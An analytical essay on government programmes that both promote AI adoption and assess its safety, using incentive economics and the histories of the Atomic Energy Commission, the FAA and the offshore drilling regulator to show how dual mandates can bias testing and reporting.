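# Public programmes that both promote AI adoption and assess whether it is safe

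## Why one programme is given both duties, and how they can conflict

Governments commonly want hospitals, firms and public offices to adopt artificial intelligence (AI), and they want to know beforehand that it will not do serious harm. Some governments give a single organisation a dual mandate, which is a duty both to promote a technology's use and to judge its safety. Adoption means bringing AI systems into ordinary use, whether by a firm, a hospital, a public body or an individual. Safety assessment means testing or study intended to show whether a system can go into use without unacceptable harm.

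The arrangement is older than AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civil nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress broke it up in the 1970s. Current examples include the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two funding programmes of England's National Health Service, the UK AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office.

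Governments often give one agency goals that can conflict. The economist Jean Tirole, in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Unless legislators specify how many jobs a given cut in pollution is worth, the agency has to decide for itself what is reasonable. A mandate to spread AI and keep it safe likewise leaves the programme to decide how many months of delay are worth accepting to avoid one injury.

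The effect of a dual mandate depends on the kind of body that holds it. A funder can refuse to pay for a product, but it cannot stop the maker from selling it elsewhere. A standards body writes technical specifications or measurement methods, which are usually voluntary, so its influence depends on others adopting them. A regulator can forbid a sale, order a withdrawal or impose a fine. If a regulator is too lenient with a product, there may be no other body to catch the mistake, whereas a regulator can still catch a funder's mistake, at least in principle.

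### Where the two duties meet

Three decisions give a promoting body the chance to shape what anyone learns about safety.

Framing is how a programme states its problem, for example as "barriers to adoption" or as "risks of deployment". Suppose the doctors at a hospital distrust a tool that reads chest scans. A programme about barriers would see their distrust as the obstacle and naturally respond with training or reassurance. If the programme were about risks, the same distrust would be a reason to find out what the doctors have noticed.

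Project selection is the choice of which proposals, products or tests the programme funds or carries out. It includes commissioning evaluations, in which the programme pays an outside team to study a product or the programme itself. Even an honest team may produce findings that suit the programme, because the programme chose the question, the comparison and the length of the study.

Then comes reporting. Selective reporting means publishing some results and not others, in a way that depends on what they show.

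These decisions affect one another, which makes a body's record hard to interpret. A programme that never runs tests that could produce awkward results can publish everything it finds and look more candid than one that ran such a test and withheld the results for six months.

### The case for one body

Few people know enough to test an advanced AI system, and the same knowledge is useful for both duties. An engineer who has helped a hospital install a tool has seen it fail on a busy ward, which a laboratory tester has not. Adoption and safety staff who work in the same building also learn from each other.

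Having both duties also helps a programme get access to models. Nobody outside the developing company can test an unreleased model unless the company provides it, which is voluntary where no law requires it. Companies are more willing to cooperate with a body that also helps the industry than with one that can only report problems. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, emphasises this advantage. It describes the agreements of August 2024 under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST's institute access to major new models before and after release, and it argues that only a government agency can bring all the relevant parties together. A speaker from NIST likewise told members of the agency's AI consortium that their data, models and "learnings" would be a critical part of the work.

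The most ambitious argument is that the two duties are really one, because safety produces adoption. NIST's AI centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, took this view. When its director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented the institute's plans in June 2024, a slide headed "Our belief" read: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation" (NIST, 2024). The mission statement in the same slides is narrower. It commits the institute to advancing the science of AI safety and "the implementation and adoption of that science", which means adopting safety methods, not AI products. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, used a shorter version of the argument, "Safety fosters innovation", in its release on the institute's strategic vision.

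This argument has some support. Brookings argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market is a way to "scare away individual and institutional customers". The same commentary cites NIST's tests of facial recognition. Since 2017 the agency has ranked voluntarily submitted algorithms by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, and buyers use the rankings to compare brands. The same measurements therefore protect the public and help the market. But this is one example, and it shows only that buyers find test results useful, not that AI spreads faster where it is tested more rigorously. NIST itself described its chain as a belief.

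The argument also has a weakness. Customers can't see how safe a system actually is, so they respond to what is reported about its safety. A tester who finds a fault and publishes it lowers trust, and for a while adoption, whereas trust holds up if the tester says nothing. Defenders of the argument can answer that hidden faults eventually come out and do more damage when they do, and over ten years they may well be right. But a minister or programme director may have moved on by then, leaving someone else to deal with the scandal.

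The trust argument also does not justify a dual mandate. If safety leads to adoption, a body responsible only for safety will increase adoption anyway. The case for giving one programme both duties has to rest on expertise and access, which are practical advantages that a government can weigh against the drawbacks.

### One task that is easy to count

The best-known account of those costs comes from labour economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. Their running example is the schoolteacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Scores capture basic skills. They do not capture curiosity or clear writing, so a teacher who responds to the pay scheme will move hours from the second kind of teaching to the first. (A footnote records a ninth-grade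 teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, went further and passed her pupils the answers.)

An AI programme can be in the same position as the teacher. An office might have 200 working days a month to divide between helping hospitals install AI tools, at ten days per hospital, and testing whether the tools are safe. People outside the office can count the hospitals it has helped, but they can't tell a thorough test from a cursory one. In this example, thoroughness is the number of testing days divided by 200, and the value to the public is the number of hospitals multiplied by thoroughness, so neither task is worth anything without the other.

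| Days on uptake | Days on testing | Hospitals (visible) | Thoroughness (invisible) | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 160 | 40 | 16 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If the ministry gives the office £10,000 of extra budget for each new hospital, every day moved from testing to installation earns the office £1,000, and the office has no incentive to keep testing. It therefore spends all its time on installation, which doubles the number of hospitals but reduces the value of its work to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that if the unmeasured task is essential and the worker does not mind how their time is divided, the best contract pays a flat wage with no bonus. Measuring the countable task more accurately does not help, because the harm comes from neglecting the task that nobody can measure.

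The result is less discouraging for dual mandates than it looks. On a flat budget, a worker who does not care how the hours are split will follow the employer's wishes, so the office in the table will spend 100 hours on each duty. The conflict arises when one programme has both duties but is rewarded for only one of them.

It also matters whether the tasks compete. In the general form of the model, rewarding the countable task makes sense only when B₁ is larger than B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. Here B₁ is the value of a little more countable work, B₂ is the value of a little more uncountable work, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of uncountable work that the worker drops for each extra unit of countable work. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is negative, the tasks help each other. More installation makes testing easier, so a reward for uptake brings more of both. This is the expertise argument in algebraic form. Much of the dispute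 over dual mandates is about whether C₁₂/C₂₂ is positive or negative, which nobody has measured for AI programmes and which probably differs between them. For example, the tasks help each other when an engineer learns about safety while working on a ward, but they compete when a manager has to fund two teams from one budget.

Where the tasks do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured work in one job and the hard-to-measure work in another. The employer can then strongly reward the measured work without drawing effort away from the other job. In the example, an installation office on a bonus might work 120 days and reach 12 hospitals, while a separate testing office on a flat budget still works 100 days. Thoroughness stays at 0.5 and the value rises to 6.

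But suppose the testers find a fifth less after the split because developers no longer return their calls. Thoroughness then drops to 0.4 and the value to 4.8, which is worse than the old joint office achieved on its flat budget. The two economists acknowledged this limit. They wrote that quality and output "cannot always be separated" and that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to sort tasks into distinct jobs.

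### Why flat pay is not enough

Tirole explains why the problem remains even though civil servants usually earn a flat wage, as the model prescribes, rather than a commission for each hospital that adopts AI. Formal rewards in government are weak, so officials work for their reputations, which decide promotions and later jobs and depend on what other people look at.

His argument, which draws on joint work with the economist Mathias Dewatripont, concerns an official who has two tasks and wants to show that she is able. An official of low ability would fail at both tasks however she divided her time, so one clear success is enough to prove ability, and a second adds nothing. She therefore does best to put all her effort into one task and make sure it succeeds. She chooses the task that superiors and future employers are watching. They watch it because able people put their effort there, so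 the arrangement sustains itself. Officials can sometimes split their effort evenly instead, but in one version of the model even a slight private preference for one task is enough to end the even split.

Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson as saying that agencies with a strong sense of mission give "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to anything outside it. Wilson's examples include diplomats who take little interest in the security of their own embassies.

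Under the theory, either duty can come to dominate. A programme whose staff came from safety research, and hope to return to it, could settle on testing as its mission and treat deployment as a secondary task. In either case, the programme formally keeps both duties. If anything pulls AI programmes towards promotion, it is that a minister can announce how many hospitals are using AI this year, whereas accidents that did not happen go unreported.

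### Asking one investigator for both sides

Even if a government finds an office with no leaning either way, it may still fail to get the evidence against deployment. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason for this, and Tirole's earlier lecture contains a simple version.

A ministry can expand the use of an AI tool, cut it back, or carry on as before. There may be evidence for expansion, for cutting back, for both, or for neither. If only one kind turns up, the ministry acts on it. If neither turns up, or both do, it carries on as before. An investigator can look for either kind of evidence, and each search costs £10,000 of effort and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The ministry cannot judge the quality of the search, so it pays the investigator £100,000 if policy changes in either direction and nothing if it does not.

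One search earns the investigator 0.6 × £100,000 − £10,000, or £50,000 on average. With two searches, policy changes only if exactly one succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 per cent. The average return falls to £28,000, so the investigator stops after one search. Raising the reward to £1 million widens the gap, with an average return of £590,000 for one search and £460,000 for two. The difficulty arises because, as *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) puts it in summarising the argument, two conflicting findings look to the investigator just like no finding at all. They cancel out, and the investigator is not paid for the work.

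That investigator was neutral, but an office with a duty to promote AI gets credit when use expands and little or none when it shrinks. If the reward for cutting back is zero, the second search lowers the average return from £50,000 to £4,000. The office may therefore never start searching for harms, even if everyone in it is honest.

If rewards are equal in both directions and the investigator can hide evidence, he will now run both searches, because a success in either one is enough to earn the reward. His average return rises to £64,000. The ministry gets more effort, but 36 per cent of the time the investigator finds evidence on both sides and reveals only one. Tirole remarks that a lone investigator has an incentive to hide evidence in this way to show "that he has been busy".

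*Advocates* proposes hiring two investigators, neither of whom has to be impartial, assigning each of them one side, and paying each only if that side wins, as courts do. With the figures above, a prize of about £41,700 for the winner is just enough to cover the cost of each search, so both searches take place. By this reasoning, a promoting agency and a separate safety agency, each a little one-sided, can together tell a government more than one balanced agency would.

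Using advocates also has drawbacks. An advocate who finds evidence for the other side has no reason to disclose it, and Tirole notes that this can keep policy at the status quo. Beniers and colleagues show that it costs less to have the two sides search in turn, as when a spending ministry makes its case and the finance ministry then attacks it, but the decision takes longer. That delay is a serious drawback for a technology that changes every few months. The argument for using two advocates also depends on their rewards being tied to the decision. If a government could observe and reward each sound piece of evidence directly, whichever side it supported, one investigator would do as well as two.

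Tirole offers another reason for a second body, which applies to projects already under way. Suppose a programme has spent £10 million on an AI product, or £30 million because the supplier overran, and finishing it will cost £5 million more and bring benefits of £8 million. A sensible single body will finish the project either way, because the money already spent can't be recovered. The supplier can foresee this, so it has little reason to keep the early costs down. It has more reason to do so if control passes to a stricter body whenever costs overrun. Tirole had budgets in mind, with a finance ministry as the strict body, but the logic seems to apply to poor early test results too, since a body that has already paid for a rollout will tend to find that continuing is now the better choice.

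### Ten tests, six reports

Now suppose the tests do take place, and a programme tests an AI tool in ten hospitals. The tool does well in six and badly in four. The programme publishes accurate reports on the six good results and nothing on the other four.

A reader who initially thought every success rate equally likely would conclude from six successes in six trials that the tool has a 7/8 chance, or about 88 per cent, of working in the next hospital. (The rule is to add one to the successes and two to the trials.) Given all ten results, including the four failures, the same reader would put the chance at 7/12, or about 58 per cent. The reader would then expect about 42 failures in the next hundred hospitals, rather than 12 or 13. A fact-checker would not catch this problem, because every sentence in the six reports is true.

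There is a well-known reason to think this should not work. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who may keep quiet about his product but cannot lie about it. Buyers who know he is holding something back will assume the worst, so his best course is to tell them everything.

In a simple example, each programme has tested one tool and scored it from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely. If readers assumed that an unpublished score was average, at 5.5, every programme with a 6 or better would publish. Readers would notice that only scores from 1 to 5 stay hidden and lower their guess to 3. Programmes with a 4 or 5 would then publish, the guess would fall to 2, and this would continue until only programmes with a 1 gained nothing by publishing. Readers could then infer the score from a programme's silence, so no disclosure law would be necessary.

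Milgrom's condition is that the decision-maker "can detect any withholding of information". If the buyer does not know that there is something to withhold, the unravelling stops early.

Suppose ten of twenty programmes tested their tools and got one each of the scores from 1 to 10, while the other ten never ran the test. Outsiders cannot tell which programmes ran it, and they assume an untested tool is average, with a score of 5.5. Programmes that scored 5 or more publish their results and the four that scored lower stay silent, because readers put a silent programme at about 4.6, the average over the ten untested tools and the four low scorers. A programme that scored 2 is therefore rated well above its true score, even though readers have reasoned correctly, because they don't know whether it ran the test.

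Pre-deployment evaluations, which test an AI model before its developer releases it, can easily fall into this gap. Unless the tester or the developer announces the test, perhaps nobody else knows about it.

Many readers are also less suspicious than Milgrom's buyers. Beniers and colleagues describe later work by Milgrom and John Roberts on a decision-maker who relies only on the information received and infers nothing from what is missing. Such a reader does better when several parties with opposed interests send information, since one of them will usually want to supply what another left out. This is another argument for separate bodies, though a journalist or a rival company with access to the tool might also supply the missing information.

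### Telling a tilt from an instruction

A programme that spends nine-tenths of its money on adoption may be doing exactly what the legislature told it to do, in which case its critics disagree with the legislature. A mandate has tilted when the body departs from its instructions to favour one duty, and no reason unrelated to the results explains why. The tilt can favour either duty. An office that withheld good results to keep a product off hospital wards would also have tilted.

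Comparing a programme's instructions with its own documents shows whether it has narrowed its task. If a statute requires a body to find out whether certain tools are safe, but its call for proposals covers only ways to speed them up, the body has narrowed the task. It has not done so if the minister asked for speed in the letter of instruction. It also helps to know whether anyone wrote down in advance what result would stop the rollout. If no finding could halt a programme, it is not assessing safety in any useful sense, although its sponsors may have intended this.

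An outsider can learn little about how a programme selects projects from the list of funded projects without the list of rejected ones. The programme may have funded no studies of harms because nobody applied to do them. But if reviewers scored the safety proposals as highly as the others and the programme funded fewer of them, that needs explaining. A study that ends early, soon after its first bad results, also needs explaining.

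Reporting allows something closer to a calculation. In the earlier example of ten tests with four bad results, someone might obtain the full list and find that the programme had withheld exactly those four. If it had chosen which four to withhold without regard to their results, the chance of this would be 1 in 210, which is strong evidence that the results influenced the choice. If it had withheld only two tests, both bad, the chance would be 6 in 45, or about 13 per cent, and a fair-minded critic would want more evidence.

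Even the 1 in 210 figure may have an innocent explanation. Some bad results reveal a way to break into a system, and publishing them immediately would help attackers. So it matters whether the withheld findings reached someone who could act on them, such as the developer, the hospitals or a regulator, and whether they were published once the danger had passed.

Changes over time help to separate the explanations. If a government rewrites a body's instructions and its output then shifts, the body is most likely following the new instructions. If the output shifts without new instructions, the pressure came from somewhere else. When a promoting body publishes a finding that hurts its own rollout, that is good evidence against bias, because the body had most reason to bury that finding. These inferences all depend on records of what a body began as well as what it finished. An outsider who sees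 six good reports but not the list of ten tests cannot work out how many results are missing.

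## Nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling: what separating the duties changed

Outsiders seldom see what work a body that promotes a technology starts and then drops. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is an exception, because *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) quotes the memos in which officials argued over which accidents to study and what to publish. Congress later split the AEC. It also reworded the duties of the aviation regulator, and the Interior Department divided its offshore drilling agency, so all three cases can be compared before and after the change.

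### A promoter that issued licences

Until 1954 the US government had a virtual monopoly on atomic technology. Congress then opened it to private firms, mostly because officials feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would pull ahead in civil nuclear power. The new Atomic Energy Act made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging "widespread participation" in civil atomic energy and writing rules to protect the public from radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these duties and the AEC's weapons work were "in many ways inseparable and proved to be incompatible". Both wrote as historians for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing. That agency has some interest in the old arrangement looking bad, though much of their evidence is the AEC's own words.

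AEC officials knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry, so promoting nuclear power gave them a reason to be careful, but it also made them wary of rules. For example, early drafts of the AEC's siting criteria put the minimum distance between a reactor and an active earthquake fault at a quarter to half a mile. The AEC settled on a quarter mile, or 1,320 feet, which made plants easier to site. When a utility proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, opponents measured only 1,000 feet to the edge of the San Andreas fault zone. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the shortfall minor, although they wanted a new assessment if digging revealed faults. The AEC had no geologist or seismologist of its own. Meanwhile, its officials were citing the plant to Congress as evidence that promotion was working.

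The project failed anyway, after local protesters campaigned against it and Interior Secretary Stewart Udall publicly questioned the site. Outsiders can scrutinise even a regulator with a dual mandate, provided they know what it is deciding.

### An accident study that stayed in draft

In a 1957 report for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), known as WASH-740, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the possible consequences of a severe reactor accident. Congress used the report when passing the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government covers part of the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The Act was due to expire in 1967. At a 1964 hearing, Representative Chet Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the study before seeking an extension, and a commissioner agreed that it would.

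At the first meeting, the AEC officials overseeing the work wanted objectivity, but they also wanted to avoid "over-pessimism", which might make it harder to win public acceptance of nuclear energy. They were equally worried about producing a whitewash. Brookhaven's scientists said they had too little data to estimate how likely an accident was. They assumed the safety systems failed and modelled a reactor several times larger than the one in the 1957 study.

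One early estimate put deaths at up to 45,000, but the scientists soon decided to leave that figure out. They projected $17 billion of damage and significant contamination over 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, and expected the worst case to be 40 to 100 times worse than the one estimated in 1957. Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the AEC division that fostered civil nuclear power, suggested instead studying "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards".

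The AEC did not change the question, partly because it needed a result that would alarm Congress enough to extend the Price-Anderson Act. Congress had no reason to extend the law if a serious accident could do little harm. But the AEC also wanted to avoid alarming the public.

A low estimate of the chance of a catastrophe might have helped reassure people, but there was too little evidence to support one. A contractor looked at 1,500 reactor-years of operation and was 95 per cent confident that the chance was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year. This is consistent with the standard rule that after *n* reactor-years without a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3/*n*, or 3/1,500 in this case. At that limit, a country with 100 reactors would expect a catastrophe every five years on average. Experts relying on judgement suggested that the chance might be as low as one in a billion,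 two million times lower than the contractor's limit.

Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, led the project for the agency. He proposed publishing a short summary without damage figures, followed months later by a second report with the details. He also sent drafts to the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, whose safety committee wanted the whole study reduced to a few bland phrases. Commissioner John Palfrey argued for publication. The AEC was considering reactors in cities while telling Congress that companies could not bear the liability. In his view, this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the industry.

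Palfrey lost the argument, and in June 1965 the AEC acknowledged in a two-page letter to Congress that the consequences of an accident could be "substantially more" than the 1957 report had shown. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When a campaigner asked for a copy that August, Palfrey himself replied that no new report was "in existence or contemplated".

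Walker thinks the AEC had good reason to fear that opponents would use the worst case to alarm the public. He also thinks the drafts gave engineers no vital new insight. But he calls the decision to suppress them "inept as well as ill-advised", partly because too many people already knew about the study. The letter was accurate, but a reader could not have guessed that "substantially more" meant 40 to 100 times more. The AEC also can't defend the suppression by saying that publication would have helped an attacker, and it had already shown the drafts to the industry.

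The episode also shows the weakness of partial separation. Beck belonged to the regulatory staff, and he went along with the decision. Having separate teams did little to protect the findings when the same commissioners oversaw both.

### The cooling tests

By the late 1960s engineers had realised that melted fuel in the newer, larger reactors might break through the containment building. Protection now depended on emergency cooling systems, which pump water into the core if a broken pipe drains it. The AEC had hardly tested these systems and planned a test reactor for them in Idaho.

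The AEC's spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The White House budget office had refused the increases the AEC wanted, and the official in charge, Milton Shaw, chose to protect work on the breeder reactor, a future design that would make more fuel than it used. This skewed project selection, but subtly, because the breeder money in question was also for safety research. Shaw favoured the safety of the reactor the AEC hoped to build over the safety of those that utilities were already building. The Idaho project had other problems, including a badly managed contractor, and Walker doubts that money was the main cause of its delays.

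In November and December 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling. They heated a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it escaped through the same break. The tests showed that the calculations behind the emergency cooling systems in real plants were unreliable. "We can't quantify the margin of safety we have," one of the scientists said. The tests did not show that those systems would fail, because the model had one cooling loop where commercial plants had two to four, which made it easier for water to bypass the core.

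The AEC kept the results from the public and, at first, from its oversight committee in Congress. The head of the AEC's own review learned that the researchers had dismantled the test model and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve people on the supporting work were about to lose their jobs.

The *Washington Post* broke the story on 26 May 1971. Within four weeks, without waiting for its reviewers to finish, the AEC issued interim safety criteria that limited the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had found that the tubes turned brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees or 35 minutes at 1,950, and they doubted that the limit was safe in all conditions. The AEC's chairman also asked the budget office for emergency research money and got $2 million, though one of his officials thought the programme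 needed $30 million or $40 million.

The criteria did not settle the matter, so the AEC held public hearings from January 1972. They took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. According to the critics' own account (Ford and Kendall 1974), the participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The hearings were close to the contest between advocates that Dewatripont and Tirole recommend, except that the board hearing the evidence consisted of AEC employees. Even so, they exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts and led to small but important changes in the rule. A body with both duties can produce evidence that is awkward for it if its opponents have a right to question its staff.

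### A regulator on its own

Critics had long said that the Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But President Nixon proposed a separate licensing agency, in the middle of an energy crisis, at least partly to get plants licensed faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave research and development to one new agency and licensing to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

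Walker and Wellock see the separation as a real gain, since officials with development goals could no longer so easily overrule the safety staff. A later NRC decision supports their view. The AEC had commissioned a large study of reactor accidents, and the final version, published in October 1975, found the risks very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Some critics replied that the data did not support the summary's comparisons, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. It is hard to picture the AEC of 1965 publicly backing away from a finding favourable to the nuclear industry.

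In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, the operators misread the instruments and cut the emergency water to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held and very little radiation got out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been independent for four years by then, but it had not anticipated this kind of accident.

Part of the reason was that the NRC had inherited the AEC's assumption that a loss of coolant would most likely begin with the break of a large pipe. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force, had complained in 1967 that safety research focused on unlikely accidents at the expense of "realistic" ones. The industry had an obvious interest in saying so, but after Three Mile Island the complaint looks at least half right. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, and nobody had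 put the reports together. The NRC set up an office to do this only after the accident.

The split did not end the pressure for speed either. People who want more reactors can press a separate regulator just as they pressed the AEC. For example, a think tank, the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), has proposed abolishing the NRC's mandatory hearings and confining its outside safety advisers to novel and high-risk questions. Some of this may be sensible, as routine reviews can waste experts' time.

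### A new word for promotion

Congress changed the wording of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) dual mandate but kept the agency whole. According to FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, a 1958 Act tasked the agency with both promoting civil aviation and regulating its safety. Critics attacked this combination after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996, and Congress amended the law that October.

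The U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes* show that Congress changed the FAA's duty from "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" to "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology". Congress also removed the development of air commerce from one of the aims of regulation and made safety and security the highest priority. But a neighbouring section is still titled *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*, and it requires the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

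Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, thought the change was cosmetic. She cited a note to the legislation in which the drafters said "we do not intend to change the way we do business". Her remark comes from a PBS timeline reported second-hand in a pilots' forum thread, *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*, so it is fairly weak evidence of what Congress meant.

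The Boeing 737 MAX is better evidence of what followed. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it isn't neutral. Its most serious finding about the agency is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", as quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). In a survey, FAA employees had said they thought management cared more about helping the industry reach its goals.

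The FAA also lets Boeing employees do some certification work on its behalf, and the investigators found several cases in which these employees did not tell the agency about possible safety problems. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated on its own, and called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* lists this test result among the data Boeing withheld from the FAA.

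The overruling of the experts is consistent with the promotional duty having survived its rewording and caused the failure. The missing test result can be explained equally well without that duty, because an agency that had no duty to promote aviation would still have too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft and would still rely on the manufacturer's staff. Milgrom's argument that buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence also fails here, because the FAA did not know there was a result to ask for.

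### Offshore drilling, divided and rejoined

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), set up within the Interior Department in 1982, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue and regulated safety. About a month after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, which released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, the department decided to break up the agency. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, cited the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" as his reason. By the end of 2011, separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue.

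The national commission on the spill broadly agreed with Salazar. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's view that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". The commission also found that MMS lacked money, technical expertise and adequate rules. It called the reorganisation a significant improvement but thought deeper problems remained. Separating inspection from royalty collection does not give inspectors the expertise to find faults in a deep-water well.

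*Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary published at Middlebury College, argues that MMS hurried permits through because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. If so, the agency was following political instructions, and a separate safety bureau would face the same politicians.

The government has now reversed half of the reform. In July 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* put leasing and safety back into one bureau but left revenue collection outside it. The department says it kept revenue separate to avoid conflicts of interest, so it accepts that part of the case made in 2010. It describes any other conflict as merely "perceived". It argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed "operational failures by companies and operators", and that the safety rules written since remain in force.

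This is a fair account of why the well blew out, but it doesn't explain why the regulator failed to prevent it. The department's practical reasons for the merger are stronger. The two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, overlapping workforces, and offices in the same cities. The department also expects the merger to serve the administration's "energy dominance" agenda, the sort of aim that worried the reformers of 2010.

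*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* describes a letter in which members of Congress ask whether the Department of the Interior is "collapsing the firewall between resource development and independent safety oversight". Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals* reports a largely positive response from industry. That response is weak evidence about safety, since oil companies would welcome quicker decisions whether or not safety suffered.

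The merger's effect on safety will be hard to isolate, although joining, dividing and rejoining one agency could in principle be a useful experiment. The administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent while adding work on seabed minerals. If accidents become more common, the merger, the cuts and the extra work could each have contributed. The department's count of about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025 provides a baseline, but shows little about how thorough the inspections were.

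### Beyond the famous failures

These three histories are weak evidence that dual mandates cause disasters, because people usually examine an agency's structure after something has gone wrong, and few write books about the dual-mandate agencies where nothing did. Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, takes up this problem in *Structured to Fail?* (2017), which combines statistical work on federal agencies with case studies. A Cato Institute review of the book lists the cases as MMS, the Federal Reserve and Japan's nuclear regulator at the time of the Fukushima disaster.

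Statistical evidence supports part of the popular view. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, compares a broad set of US agencies and finds that those running more programmes perform worse. This is mainly because such agencies are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people, rather than because of the number of programmes itself. MMS, for example, treated the same oil company as both a valued leaseholder and a possible offender. An AI programme that helps a company get its product into hospitals and then assesses that product's safety faces the same conflict.

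This comparison measures agencies' general performance across many kinds of work, so it can't show how many accidents a dual mandate causes. A gap between joined and single-purpose agencies also doesn't show that splitting one would help, because legislators may join duties where the work is hardest to divide. Suppose a joint drilling agency scores 60 out of 100 and single-purpose agencies average 75. If the agency is split and the two new bureaus fall 20 points below that average because each drilling plan has to pass back and forth between them, they score 55, lower than the joint agency's score. Carrigan warns that separation can lead to neglected goals or failures of coordination, and his earlier dissertation concludes that joining functions can still be better than dividing them, even though combined regulators tend to do worse.

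Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, offers a different explanation in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argues that agencies will consistently fall short on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. His reason, in a passage quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), is that success on such goals earns an agency few rewards. This applies the multitask model to government, and it fits the AEC well. Congress could count reactor licences and follow progress on the breeder reactor, but even the scientists could not measure the margin of safety in the cooling systems.

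Biber's explanation also helps account for the problems that persisted after the duties were separated. An agency with only one duty still has some tasks that are easier to count than others. The NRC could show that a plant met its rules for a large pipe break, but it had much less to show for the dull work of comparing small faults at different plants, which might have given warning of Three Mile Island. If this is right, some of the neglect that people blame on promotion would also occur in an agency responsible only for safety.

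### Agencies that could say no

The AEC could refuse a licence, the FAA a certificate and MMS a permit, so when they were lenient, a dangerous project could go ahead. A body that only funds AI has no such power, and a regulator may still catch risks it misses, so these histories can't show how much harm a biased funder would do.

These cases also can't show how much a split would achieve for AI. In 1974 Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could keep a reactor shut. A government that moved safety assessment out of an AI funder would create an office that could report findings but had no veto, so its influence would depend on who read them. The office might also lose access to the companies, which the NRC could demand as a condition of a licence. The revenue conflict at the Minerals Management Service has no close parallel in AI either, because AI funders mostly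 spend public money instead of collecting it from the firms they assess.

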